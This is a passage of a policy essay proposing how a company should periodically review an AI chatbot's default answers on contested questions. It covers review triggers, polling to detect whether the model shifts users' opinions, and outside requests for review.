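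Each decision needs a review date because opinions, laws and arguments change. In an earlier case, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor recalled that in 1972 the trend in American states might have suggested a consensus against the death penalty. If the court had declared one, she wrote, the mistake would have been "frozen into constitutional law". A company can change a model's default more easily than a court can reverse itself, but only if someone is responsible for checking whether it should. Questions near the threshold need checking more often. A referendum, a major court ruling or a serious new argument should trigger an early review.

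The reviewers should also ask whether the model has changed people's opinions. They could keep a poll from before the default was introduced and compare how opinions later change among heavy users of the model and people who rarely use it. The comparison would be imperfect because people who choose to use a chatbot heavily also differ from others in other ways, but a sudden shift towards the model's answer among heavy users alone would be a warning.

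Outsiders also need a way to request a review, since people who hold a neglected view are often the first to notice that a model has dismissed it. The company should judge these requests by their arguments and evidence, not by the number of signatures, which a campaign could drive up.
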